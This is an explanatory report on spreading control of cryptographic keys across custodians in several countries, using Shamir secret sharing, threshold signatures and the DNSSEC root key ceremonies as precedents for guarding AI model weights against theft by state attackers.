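# Trust roots and keys held by custodians in several countries, as precedents for holding AI model weights

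## Keys, quorums and what a weight custodian would hold

Some digital keys matter to so many people that their operators have decided not to leave them with one person, company or country. The internet's domain name system, the Tor anonymity network and many large cryptocurrency funds all spread control of their keys over several custodians. A custodian here is a person or organisation whose cooperation others need to use or recover a protected key or secret. AI developers may face the same decision about the weights of frontier models. Which existing arrangement would show whether custodians in several countries could protect those weights?

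Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has the hardware and software to run them has the model. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the core intellectual property and operational logic of an AI system, and lists replication, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of theft or tampering. Some companies already share control over weights internally. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections against non-state attackers. Two employees of one firm are a kind of quorum, but one government can give orders to both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for defences that could plausibly hold against the most capable state attackers, even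 when the target is a top priority for them. An international group of custodians would need similar defences, since the likely attackers include the governments of the countries where the custodians live.

### Keys and the devices that hold them

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. In the simplest form, one secret key both encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, so anyone can encrypt a message that only the owner can read. A key pair can also be used to sign messages. The owner combines a message with the private key to produce a number, called a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that it matches the message. A valid signature is evidence that someone with the private key approved that exact message, but signing does not hide what the message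 says.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request without releasing it. An intruder who takes over a computer connected to the HSM may be able to make it sign things for as long as the intrusion lasts, but should not be able to copy the key.

A weight custodian (one whose cooperation others need to decrypt, recover or run a model's weights) would probably not hold any weights. The usual way to protect a large file is to encrypt it with a short key, here called a wrapping key, and then guard that key. Encrypting the wrapping key with another key would still leave the second key to guard.

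### Splitting a secret

A key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost in a single accident, but keeping copies in several places gives thieves more chances to steal it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) offers a way around this problem. It starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each scientist a single number, called a share. Any k of the n shares recover the secret, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. A rule that any k of n custodians can act, but fewer cannot, is called a k-of-n quorum.

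A 2-of-3 example fits on a few lines. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2 and −4 becomes 7. Let the secret be 7. The dealer, the person who does the splitting, picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

q(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

The secret is the constant term, the height of the line at x = 0. The three custodians receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

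- Custodian 1: q(1) = 10
- Custodian 2: q(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- Custodian 3: q(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 meet. The line goes from 10 to 2 between their points, so its slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Custodians 2 and 3 find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3 and take two steps back from x = 2 to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Custodians 1 and 3 see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

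Custodian 1 cannot work out the secret alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on through all eleven candidates. Exactly one line fits each candidate, and the dealer was equally likely to have drawn any of them. More computing power does not help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret. For larger quorums, the dealer replaces the line with a curve, a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. The prime must be larger than both the secret and n.

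The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. The dealer keeps the 7, draws a new slope, say 6, and hands out 2, 8 and 3. A thief who combines custodian 1's old share with custodian 2's new one gets 1 instead of 7. Shamir recommended doing this often, so that a thief cannot collect shares slowly over the years. The protection depends on the custodians destroying their old shares, since any two old ones still give 7.

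NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report from the American standards institute, notes that perfect secrecy of this kind makes every share as large as the secret. If the weights were split directly among nine custodians, each would store a file as big as the model. Other schemes make each share up to k times smaller, but their secrecy depends on the strength of a cipher. If a 256-bit wrapping key is split instead, size hardly matters, because each share is about 32 bytes long and fits on a sheet of paper.

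Splitting a key does not protect it from the dealer, who splits it and so has seen the whole key. NIST describes protocols in which the custodians generate a key together, so that nobody ever holds all of it.

### Four arrangements that look alike

"Several people hold the key" can describe at least four different systems, and they fail in different ways.

In one arrangement, the custodians bring their shares together and rebuild the secret. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing machine accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir wrote that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret. That is true only between signings. During a signing, the machine holds the whole key, and if someone has tampered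 with it, it could keep a copy that lets a thief sign cheques without the cards.

A threshold signature avoids this moment. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) define a threshold scheme as a joint computation that carries out a cryptographic algorithm without ever combining the key in one place. In the example above, custodians 1 and 2 could recover the secret as 2 × q(1) − q(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which custodians take part, so each custodian can multiply its own share, apply the result to the message in private and send back only a partial signature. The sum of the partial signatures is a signature under the whole key.

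FROST, a published protocol of this type, adds protection against forgery and takes two rounds. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies that each signer first commits to fresh random values, then returns a partial signature computed from the message, its key share and everyone's commitments. A coordinator adds the partial signatures together, and the result looks like a single signer's signature, so an outsider cannot tell who took part. Similar methods exist for decryption, which encrypted weights would need. NIST is still gathering material on threshold methods before it makes recommendations, and its page on the call lists 24 preview talks for September and October 2026.

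Separate keys with a vote are simpler. Each custodian has a complete private key, and whoever relies on the result counts the valid signatures. Tor's directory authorities vote this way, and a multisignature wallet moves funds only when k separate keys have signed. There is no master key to steal, and everyone can see who approved what. However, replacing a key is harder than refreshing a share, because everyone who checks signatures has to learn the new public key. A vote also does not decrypt anything, so if custodians voted on the use of encrypted weights, some machine would still have to hold the decryption key and use it only as the vote allowed.

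In the remaining arrangement, the whole key sits inside an HSM, and the custodians hold only credentials, such as smartcards, that switch the device on. The root of the domain name system works largely like this in normal operation. Custodians who took all their cards but not the device could not sign anything. Whoever controls the room with the device is involved in every use of the key, and anyone who extracted the key could use it without the cards.

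These differences matter for an agreement between governments, because a state that knows only that its citizen is a "key holder" cannot tell whether that person could help rebuild a secret or could only refuse to take part.

### Who can act and who can block

If any k of n custodians can act, it takes n − k + 1 to stop them, because that leaves only k − 1. The number is the same whether the missing custodians refuse, die or lose their shares.

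| Rule | Fewest who can act | Fewest who can block | Losses it survives | Smallest coalitions that can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 35 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 126 |

Under a 2-of-3 or 5-of-9 rule, misusing the system takes as many people as blocking it. Shamir recommended this balance, n = 2k − 1, for guarding keys. A 3-of-7 rule favours availability. Like 5-of-9, it survives four losses, and it needs two fewer custodians, but any of 35 possible groups of three can misuse it. That seems a reasonable choice where the main fear is losing the key, but a poor one where the main fear is a secret copy.

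Quorums are counted in shares, and one custodian can hold several. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three, which lets the president sign alone under a 3-of-n rule. The blocking number is the number of shares needed to block signing permanently, but in FROST a single signer chosen for a session can make that session fail by refusing to take part or sending invalid data. The coordinator then has to start again without that signer.

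### When separate custodians are not separate

All of this arithmetic assumes non-collusion, meaning that fewer than k custodians will ever pool what they hold, whether willingly, under pressure or because one intruder has broken into all of them. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on private computation with two servers, shows how much can depend on this assumption. The two servers can reconstruct the user's data together but not alone, so better mathematics cannot remove the assumption from any such design.

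If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of compromising each custodian, independently of the rest, the chance of compromising enough of them to meet the quorum is 2.8% for 2-of-3, 2.6% for 3-of-7 and 0.09% for 5-of-9. A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in a device they all use, would compromise every custodian at once. Adding a 1% chance of such a failure raises the 5-of-9 figure to about 1.1%, twelve times what it was, and adding custodians will not bring it below 1%.

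*P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, repeats the usual reasons for assuming that the parties won't collude, which come from a Microsoft statement of 2011. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate. The paper also cites products that rely on separation, including the messaging service Signal, whose recovery system uses secure hardware from different platforms, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which divides trust between its own server and the user's device. These reasons suit rival companies well but are weaker against a government, which can pay for collusion, change the law and order the parties to cooperate.

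*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) notes that much academic work assumes, without giving reasons, that servers will not collude. The paper describes a developer who splits users' keys across machines at several cloud providers but still administers every machine, so a thief with the developer's password gets all the keys. Its survey of real deployments found that the well-separated systems were hard to set up and that others had compromised on separation. In the cryptocurrency custody systems it covered, a single company installed and maintained all the HSMs that shared a signing key. Customers had to trust that the company was honest during setup, because they could not check. If the company then locked itself out of the machines for safety, it could no longer repair them.

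Dauterman and colleagues therefore propose an auditing system that lets users verify what code each machine is running and publishes a permanent record of every change. They accept that this detects misbehaviour but does not prevent it. To get as close as they can to real independence, they would give control to different organisations, with different cloud providers, hardware and perhaps locations.

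Location needs the most care, because "spread across several countries" can refer to four things. The custodians' nationalities affect their loyalties and which states can make claims on them as citizens. Their countries of residence determine which police can reach them. The secret, or the device that contains it, may be in one country or several, which determines who can seize it. The government where the system's operator has its legal seat can give the operator orders, wherever the custodians are. *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* (Patience, 2026), for example, describes how an American export-control action took two of Anthropic's models offline for users worldwide in June 2026.

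One of the four kinds of spread can shrink while another stays the same, even if nobody changes the rules. In a 5-of-9 quorum with three citizens from each of three countries, all living at home, no government can reach more than three custodians, so none can act or block alone. If two foreign custodians move to one of these countries, its police can reach five, which is enough to act or to block, although the list of nationalities is unchanged.

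The domain name system, Tor and the cryptocurrency wallets differ in what each custodian holds (a share, a whole key or a credential), which coalition can act (counting the operator and whoever controls the building), which coalition can block action, and who would notice if a coalition misused the system. For weights, the hardest question is who would notice misuse. A false signature does no harm until it reaches someone, who can then keep it as evidence, but the theft of a secret may often be undetectable, as NIST warns of keys.

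## DNSSEC root: custodians from many countries, key in one

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its original design has no strong protection against forged answers, so someone who can tamper with the traffic can send a user to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, a set of later extensions, adds signatures that let a resolver (the computer that looks up names for users) check that an answer came from the right source and that nobody altered it on the way.

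DNSSEC checks start at the root zone, a public list of top-level domains such as .com and .ch. For each domain that uses DNSSEC, the list includes a fingerprint of the domain's own key. Once a resolver has checked the root's signature on the fingerprint for .ch, it can recognise the real .ch key and use it to check names under .ch. No higher key exists to confirm the root's key, so resolver operators have to install its public half in advance. This makes it a trust root, meaning a key that many systems accept without further proof and use to decide what else to trust.

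### Two keys and two operators

The root zone has a key signing key (KSK), which signs only the zone's set of public keys, and a zone signing key (ZSK), which signs all the other records. In most zones one operator runs both, but at the root they belong to different organisations, as Verisign explained in CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Verisign, an American company, keeps the ZSK and signs the zone with it every day. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, shares responsibility for the KSK with its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which does the work. The *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), which PTI published under the older name IANA, bars anyone from having a role in access to both keys.

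PTI needs the KSK only four times a year. Verisign sends PTI a request containing the public zone keys for the coming quarter, and PTI signs them and sends them back. The signed response covers nine slots of about ten days each. Every signature is valid for 21 days, so signatures for neighbouring slots overlap, and Verisign can run the root for the whole quarter without anyone using the KSK again.

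An attacker who forged a KSK signature could introduce their own zone key and sign false records for any top-level domain. Verisign could sign false records without the KSK, because resolvers already accept its zone key.

### A signing ceremony, step by step

PTI uses the KSK at key ceremonies, scripted and witnessed sessions that alternate between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Both facilities have seven tiers of physical security. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), staff can pass the outer three tiers alone but can enter the ceremony room (tier 4) only in pairs, and nobody may stay there alone. The usual pair is the Ceremony Administrator, who runs the session, and an Internal Witness, who attests that everyone followed the script. The volunteers have no access rights and need an escort everywhere in the building.

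The safe room (tier 5) is a cage that opens only from the ceremony room and contains two safes (tier 6). The equipment safe holds the hardware security modules (HSMs) that store the KSK, and the credentials safe holds a set of deposit boxes. Two people know the combination of each safe, and nobody may know both combinations.

Each deposit box (tier 7) is assigned to a Crypto Officer, a volunteer from outside the operating organisations. Opening it requires the officer's own key and a guard key that the Ceremony Administrator keeps. The box holds a sealed, numbered bag containing the smartcards that help switch on the HSMs. In *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2017) named helping to open this box as the first of his two responsibilities as a Crypto Officer in Virginia.

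Staff bring the HSM and cards into the ceremony room and start a signing computer that has no network connection. It runs from an operating-system image that IANA publishes, so outsiders can inspect the software. Three of the seven Crypto Officers' cards then go into the HSM, one at a time, each with a PIN. The PIN for every card is 11223344, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so only the locks around the cards protect them.

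Verisign's request arrives on a portable drive. The signing software checks that Verisign signed each key set with its active zone key, and that the request follows on from the previous one. A Verisign representative, in person or on speakerphone, may also read out the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Everyone in the room can compare it with the hash of the file on the drive. The HSM then signs the key sets, and the administrator copies the response to a drive and switches the HSM off. Before anyone leaves, staff and volunteers seal the equipment and cards in numbered bags and lock them away again.

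A signing takes at least nine people, three of them volunteers. A ceremony in May 2022 involved 14 people and lasted six hours, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, another Crypto Officer.

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live. On its page *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025), it also invited the public to attend, though the room has space for only a few observers. The August 2026 ceremony in El Segundo signed the zone keys for the last quarter of the year. Afterward, IANA posted the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, and the logs of the signing computer and HSM on its page *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). An accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign audits the whole operation every year, and IANA publishes the firm's report.

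The volunteers serve mostly as witnesses while ICANN staff work in an inner secure zone, as George Michaelson, a Crypto Officer for the Virginia facility, describes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

### Restoring a lost key

PTI keeps backup copies of the KSK in the equipment safe at each facility, in case a fire or a faulty device destroys an HSM. The copies are encrypted with a storage master key. Seven more volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, each have one share of that key, and any five can rebuild it. The same seven serve both facilities. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports that ICANN has put its newest root key into HSMs of a different make. In those devices, a "domain key" protects the backups, also with a 5-of-7 threshold.

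Five share holders who met in secret could rebuild the storage key, but they would have nothing to decrypt with it because the backups never leave the two facilities. Under the rules, reaching a backup also requires a Ceremony Administrator, an Internal Witness and someone with the combination to the equipment safe, so stealing the KSK this way would take eight people, three of them insiders. Share holders take no part in ordinary signings, but each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

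Between ceremonies, the people involved hold the following:

| Role | Holds | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto Officer (volunteer) | A metal key | One deposit box, together with the guard key |
| Recovery Key Share Holder (volunteer) | A smartcard with a share of the storage master key | The encrypted backups, together with four other shares |
| Ceremony Administrator (staff) | The guard key | Any deposit box, together with its officer's key |
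| Safe Security Controller | A combination | One of the two safes |

No volunteer takes home any part of the KSK, and the Crypto Officers do not take home the cards that help to activate it. IANA's policy requires each facility to store every component needed to activate the HSMs and use the keys. Recovery may not depend entirely on what the share holders have at home either, because under IANA's practice statement five of the seven Crypto Officers can rebuild a domain key in place of five share holders. If the officers' credentials for this are also in the deposit boxes, a single building contains everything needed for both signing and recovery.

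### Twenty-one volunteers from seventeen countries

IANA calls both groups Trusted Community Representatives (TCRs). It recruits them from members of the technical community who submit statements of interest, and excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. A background check covers their past employment, references and, where national law permits, credit records. They have no contractual duty to attend.

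IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 Crypto Officers and 7 share holders under 17 country codes. The officers for Virginia come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. The officers for California come from Tanzania, Germany, the Philippines, Sweden, Iceland, Brazil and Mauritius. Two of the share holders are listed under the United States, and the other five are listed under New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago.

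No country has close to enough custodians for a quorum. Three of the seven officers at each site have to act together, and only one officer in Virginia and none in California is American. Americans hold two of the seven recovery shares, and blocking a recovery would take three.

It is unclear from the list whether a country code stands for citizenship or residence. The officers could also come from fewer countries over time. Five of the 12 backup volunteers who may fill future vacancies are listed under the United States, and the rule against affiliates does not by itself limit how many officers come from one country.

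### Two buildings under one government

The custodians come from many countries, but the key exists only in the United States, as ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires. The contract took effect when the US Department of Commerce gave up its own agreement with ICANN. That step was meant to pass stewardship of the domain name system from the US government to an international community, but the operation stayed in the United States.

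Section 4.2(a) requires PTI to be a "wholly U.S. owned and operated corporation" incorporated in California. Section 4.2(b) requires it to do its naming work in the United States and to be able to show that "all primary operations and systems" will remain there. Section 5.2(a) calls for redundant sites in at least two geographically dispersed places "within the United States".

Section 5.2(a) sets a minimum, so it does not by itself rule out a third site abroad, and someone might argue that a backup site is not a "primary" system. But section 4.2(b) also requires PTI to perform the function in the United States, and a facility in Geneva that took its turn at signing would be hard to reconcile with that. The contract is between ICANN and PTI, with no government as a party, so they could change it without a treaty or an act of Congress, although the American government might still object.

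The operator's location creates a legal risk of its own. Californian law governs IANA's practice statement, which allows PTI to disclose confidential information when it believes in good faith that legal process, such as a subpoena, makes this necessary. Private keys and whatever is needed to recover them come first on the statement's list of confidential information, and PTI's published rules contain no promise to refuse such a demand. The statement's wording may be boilerplate, since it is based on an old Verisign document about certificates, and a legal demand alone would not extract a key from an HSM.

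### The request to look abroad

In spring 2025, ICANN invited comments on a periodic review of PTI's work. In *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, Christopher Hawker (2025) urged readers of a network operators' mailing list to ask for one of the two facilities to move to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, to protect against political instability and bias. He read section 4.2(b) as the obstacle to this move. He had no complaint about ICANN's staff and praised them at length.

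Michaelson made a similar request on 14 April 2025. According to the summary in ICANN's *Public Comment* (2025), he asked ICANN to formally review alternative locations outside the United States and suggested its sites in Geneva or Singapore. He worried that foreign volunteers might have trouble getting visas. When volunteers are absent, ICANN can use a smaller quorum and get at the materials by mechanical means, as it did during the pandemic. In his letter (published in ICANN, 2025), Michaelson accepted that ICANN understood how to do this but thought it was not ideal for either "trust" or "community" involvement.

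The review team decided that a comment about HSM practices and the resulting security of the root key was outside its scope. In ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025), the team promised to pass the comment on to the "relevant authorities" but did not address its merits.

It was unclear who those authorities are. A draft of the team's final report, ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), recommended that the contract name the body with authority over DNSSEC policy. ICANN's board approved the team's four recommendations on 14 September 2025, and an ICANN planning group gave them top priority in early 2026. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, work has begun on the recommendations and on "two comments" from the final report. These are probably the comments that the team had promised to pass on, one about the HSMs and the other about intellectual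 property. If so, Michaelson's request is still under consideration, but starting work on a comment does not mean agreeing to a foreign site. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) gives Culpeper as the location for April 2026, and the August ceremony was in El Segundo.

### Reasons to leave the key where it is

Transport is simpler within one country. PTI's trusted staff carry key material between the facilities, and IANA's policy treats a new key as compromised if anyone loses track of a package on the way. A courier flying from Virginia to California does not pass through customs, but on a flight to Geneva, officials of two countries could open the bag.

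A false root signature is also hard to exploit, since the attacker still has to intercept the victim's traffic and leaves evidence with the victim's resolver. *DNSSEC Root Signature Almost There*, a 2010 commentary on CircleID, argued that people have reason to fear subverted root signatures only if they distrust the American government and also expect it to single out their traffic. It described the volunteers' role as a good attempt at formal transparency but "far from essential". This argument is persuasive for most internet users, but less so for an arrangement that has to satisfy rival governments, which normally distrust the host and are quite likely to be singled out.

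Moving one facility abroad would also create a risk that Hawker did not discuss. Each facility has a complete working copy of the key. With one in Virginia and one in Geneva, the United States could no longer stop root signing by closing buildings on its own soil, which would be a gain. But each government could force a false signature from the building it controlled, so two states could forge signatures instead of one. To make forgery depend on both, ICANN would have to split the key itself, for instance with a threshold signature made from shares in several countries. The ceremony does not do this today. Even with a split key, Verisign would sign the zone under American law.

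### A signing service on three continents

The technology does not require the facilities to be in the United States. In June 2011 Packet Clearing House, an American non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, opened a signing facility in Singapore for countries' own top-level domains. In *New service will protect many countries' Internet domains against cybercrime* (2011), an announcement in which ICANN took part, Packet Clearing House promised further facilities in Zurich and San Jose, California. At the press conference, it said it was using the same physical and procedural security as ICANN did for the root (*PCH DNSSEC Press Conference Transcript*).

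Packet Clearing House divided its DNSSEC signing work by location. Its *Shared ccTLD DNSSEC Signing Platform* describes offline key signing keys in San Jose and Singapore, and zone signing keys, which have to stay online, in San Jose and Zurich. Slides by Bill Woodcock describe backup sites on different continents "under diverse control". The Zurich site is at SWITCH, a Swiss research network, while the San Jose site is a commercial data centre. Packet Clearing House (2024) still showed all three locations.

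ICANN has publicly supported a system run by Packet Clearing House that copies ICANN's design but keeps keys outside the United States. The comparison is limited because Packet Clearing House signs for individual countries, which can take their domains elsewhere if they lose confidence in it, whereas the world has one DNS root. Packet Clearing House's two offline facilities are also fully redundant, which suggests that either could sign without the other. If so, spreading them out protects against the closure of a facility more than against coercion.

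Where the operator card is kept may matter more than which countries the custodians and the key are in. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), staff take the HSM and laptop from the safe, but the operator card comes from the Crypto Officer's own card case, so someone who raided the safe would find the device without the card.

### If the host state gave the order

If the American government wanted a false root signature and was willing to order companies on its territory to help, it would have more reason to start with Verisign than with the KSK. Verisign's zone key signs the fingerprints of the top-level domains, so the company could produce a false fingerprint for .ch by itself. The volunteers take no part in that signing and could neither prevent it nor see it. Someone would discover the fraud only by keeping the false record and comparing it with the real one.

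If the government wanted its own zone key signed by the KSK, it might try to slip that key into a scheduled ceremony. If the hash of the request on the drive differed from the one Verisign's representative read out, the volunteer Crypto Officers could refuse to let the staff use their cards, and people watching the broadcast would see why. But a matching hash shows only that the file came from Verisign, not that every key in it is harmless. If Verisign was also under orders, the hash would match and the volunteers would probably let the signing go ahead. Someone would have to find the extra key afterwards by comparing the published signing log with the keys Verisign actually used.

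Staff could hold a secret session without the volunteers. They can enter the building, open both safes and bring the guard key. They lack only the officers' metal keys to the boxes that hold the cards, and IANA already has a procedure for when one of those keys is unavailable: staff force the box open, check its contents and replace the lock. The staffing table for this procedure calls for one Crypto Officer, but staff could drill the box open without one. The PIN for the cards is public. IANA's policy also requires emergency procedures for a ceremony that too few volunteers can attend. These are sensible precautions against lost keys and cancelled flights, but they mean that the foreign volunteers have a veto only as long as the operator respects it.

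IANA chose the combinations of people required so that, if 5% of them were dishonest, the chance of enough of them being able to conspire would be below one in a million. For an ordinary signing, with the minimum of two people in each staff role, the chance is about one in three million. However, this calculation treats each person as a separate risk, and a government order to the operator would reach all the staff roles at once. The system would then depend on at least five of the seven Crypto Officers being honest, and the chance that fewer than five are is about one in 270. If the staff were willing to drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes, they would not need the officers' cooperation at all.

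The volunteers make a secret session harder to hide. The next time an officer opened the box, a drilled lock or a bag with the wrong serial number could reveal the break-in. That might take a while, since each facility hosts only two ceremonies a year and each ceremony needs only three officers. A government with skilled locksmiths and matching bags might leave no trace. The building's cameras and entry logs would record the visit, but PTI keeps those records, and the order might forbid it to disclose them. A volunteer who noticed something could speak more freely, at least after returning home. During a ceremony, the Crypto Officers are in the United States, where police can detain them and courts can give them orders, whatever their nationality. The share holders can stay in their own countries, but ordinary signing doesn't require them.

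Openly seizing one building would be simpler still. The government would have the HSMs, the cards and the encrypted backups, and could sign whatever it liked. IANA's rules allow the KSK to sign only key sets, and for no more than 21 days at a time, but they bind only PTI. Everyone would at least know about the seizure. PTI aims to be able to publish an interim replacement key within 48 hours of a compromise, but PTI is an American company, and its other facility is also in the United States.

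If the government took both buildings, the volunteers abroad could not restore the key. Five share holders could rebuild the storage master key in another country, but the government would hold every backup of the root key. Someone outside the country would have to create a new root key and persuade resolver operators around the world to install it. Those operators are a stronger check on the host state than the volunteers, because they decide which root key their machines trust. They would have weeks or months to act, depending on the date, because the root could run on signatures that Verisign already had.

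The share holders make it harder to turn the backups into a freely usable copy of the KSK. But IANA's recovery rules include a way to copy both the KSK and the storage key from one HSM to another without calling in the share holders, using temporary shares if required. Someone who could activate the seized HSM might be able to do the same, and perhaps decrypt the backups too.

ICANN could give the foreign volunteers a real veto by letting the Crypto Officers take their smartcards home, as the Packet Clearing House script appears to allow. A government that seized the building would then have to obtain three cards from people in several countries or defeat the HSM itself. But if five officers at each facility could not travel or refused to take part, drilling the boxes would not help, and the root would run out of valid signatures soon after the end of the quarter.

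## The DNSSEC root's record since 2010

ICANN generated the first root KSK at a ceremony on 16 June 2010 and began signing with it on 15 July, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Witnesses matter most at a key's first ceremony, because later signings would not reveal a second copy that someone kept that day. IANA lists three more keys, from 2016, 2023 and 2024. None was an emergency replacement, so ICANN has never had to change the root key because of a known theft or loss. The problems since 2010 have come from a lock, a pandemic, ageing hardware and badly configured resolvers.

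### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance there found they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault did not endanger the contents. Kim Davies, the head of IANA's services, offered the replica facility in Virginia as a fallback (Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). Using it would have taken some organising because the deposit boxes there belong to a different set of Crypto Officers.

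ICANN briefed the volunteers on its repair plan and scheduled the work for 14 February (Davies, 2020, *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*). A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, three days late. The delay did no harm because ICANN makes its signatures a quarter in advance.

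The lock withstood a professional for two days, even though he or she had permission to be there and didn't need to hide the damage, so a burglar would probably have failed. However, staff acting on a government order would not need to break in.

### The pandemic ceremony

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020. By then the safes worked but the volunteers could not travel. If nobody held a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), from a board meeting a week before the ceremony, set out four options in order of preference:

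| Option | What would happen | When ICANN would move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | A normal ceremony in Culpeper with at least three volunteers | If the head of IANA's services was not confident that it could go ahead on the day |
| B | A ceremony in Culpeper with only US-based staff and volunteers | If ICANN's president could not commit to a date, or by 8 May at the latest |
| C | A ceremony in El Segundo with a minimum of Los Angeles staff and too few volunteers in the room | If it had not happened by 19 June, with the board deciding |
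| D | No more signing of the root | None left |

Option D would have meant persuading resolver operators around the world to turn off DNSSEC checks at short notice. ICANN could not be sure that all of them would, so it expected a high risk of widespread outages. It also feared that trust in DNSSEC might never recover.

Option B relied on the three of Virginia's seven Crypto Officers who lived in the United States. All three would have had to attend, because activating the HSMs takes three officers, and only two could make the planned date. In 2020, then, the US government could have seized the building and also had a full quorum of its officers within reach of its police. No rule forbids this. Anyone who relied on IANA's list would have missed it, because the list's country codes do not reliably show where officers live. Only two of Virginia's officers at the time are listed under the United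 States. One of California's officers lived on the American east coast and another in Spain, according to Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, but none of that site's officers at the time has either country's code.

ICANN chose option C and moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near its headquarters. Four of the Californian officers posted their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff, wrapped in opaque material inside tamper-evident bags. Murphy reported that each key went to a different employee, so nobody received a quorum, though all the recipients worked for ICANN. Those employees stood in for the officers, who watched online (Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020)).

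Remote viewers could interrupt with questions or concerns. But an officer who saw something wrong could no longer withhold a key, because the staff already had it. In effect, the four officers had consented when they mailed their keys, before they could see what the HSM would sign.

ICANN could have proceeded without that consent. Its minutes describe both facilities as "expressly designed" to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. An internal committee had also revised the practice statement beforehand, on 6 April, to permit the new options. The revision required no formal public consultation, but ICANN still consulted widely, including with the volunteers, the auditor and Verisign.

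The volunteers' feedback helped determine how far ahead to sign. A normal ceremony produces signatures for one quarter, but this one covered three, so ICANN would not need another until about February 2021. It kept the later signatures and released them to Verisign on the usual schedule. Signing further ahead makes the root harder to block, because anyone trying to do so would have to prevent ceremonies for longer. But it also means outsiders can observe only one ceremony instead of three. The stored signatures were a modest risk, since a thief would also have needed Verisign's private zone keys to forge anything with them.

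ICANN's facilities are inside buildings that another company runs, and ICANN also worried that the company might close them. It discussed with the American government whether officials could issue special guidance to keep the site open. The host state could therefore have helped the operator, although it might also coerce it one day.

The exception lasted longer than one ceremony. Normal in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to Duane Wessels of Verisign and Roy Arends of ICANN (*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026).

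### What happens now if the officers stay away

Some of the pandemic plan is now a standing procedure. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff who cannot assemble enough Crypto Officers must tell the officers that a ceremony is coming and look for another date. If the current signatures would expire before then, staff film the session and drill open the deposit boxes. Where time permits, officers can instead send in their keys by courier, in tamper-evident packaging and with written attestations, to document who held each key in transit. Once enough officers can travel again, PTI holds an extra ceremony and gives them new keys.

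The procedure has no separate rule for officers who are able to attend but refuse. If they refused because they suspected a forged request, PTI could treat them as unavailable and drill open their safe deposit boxes.

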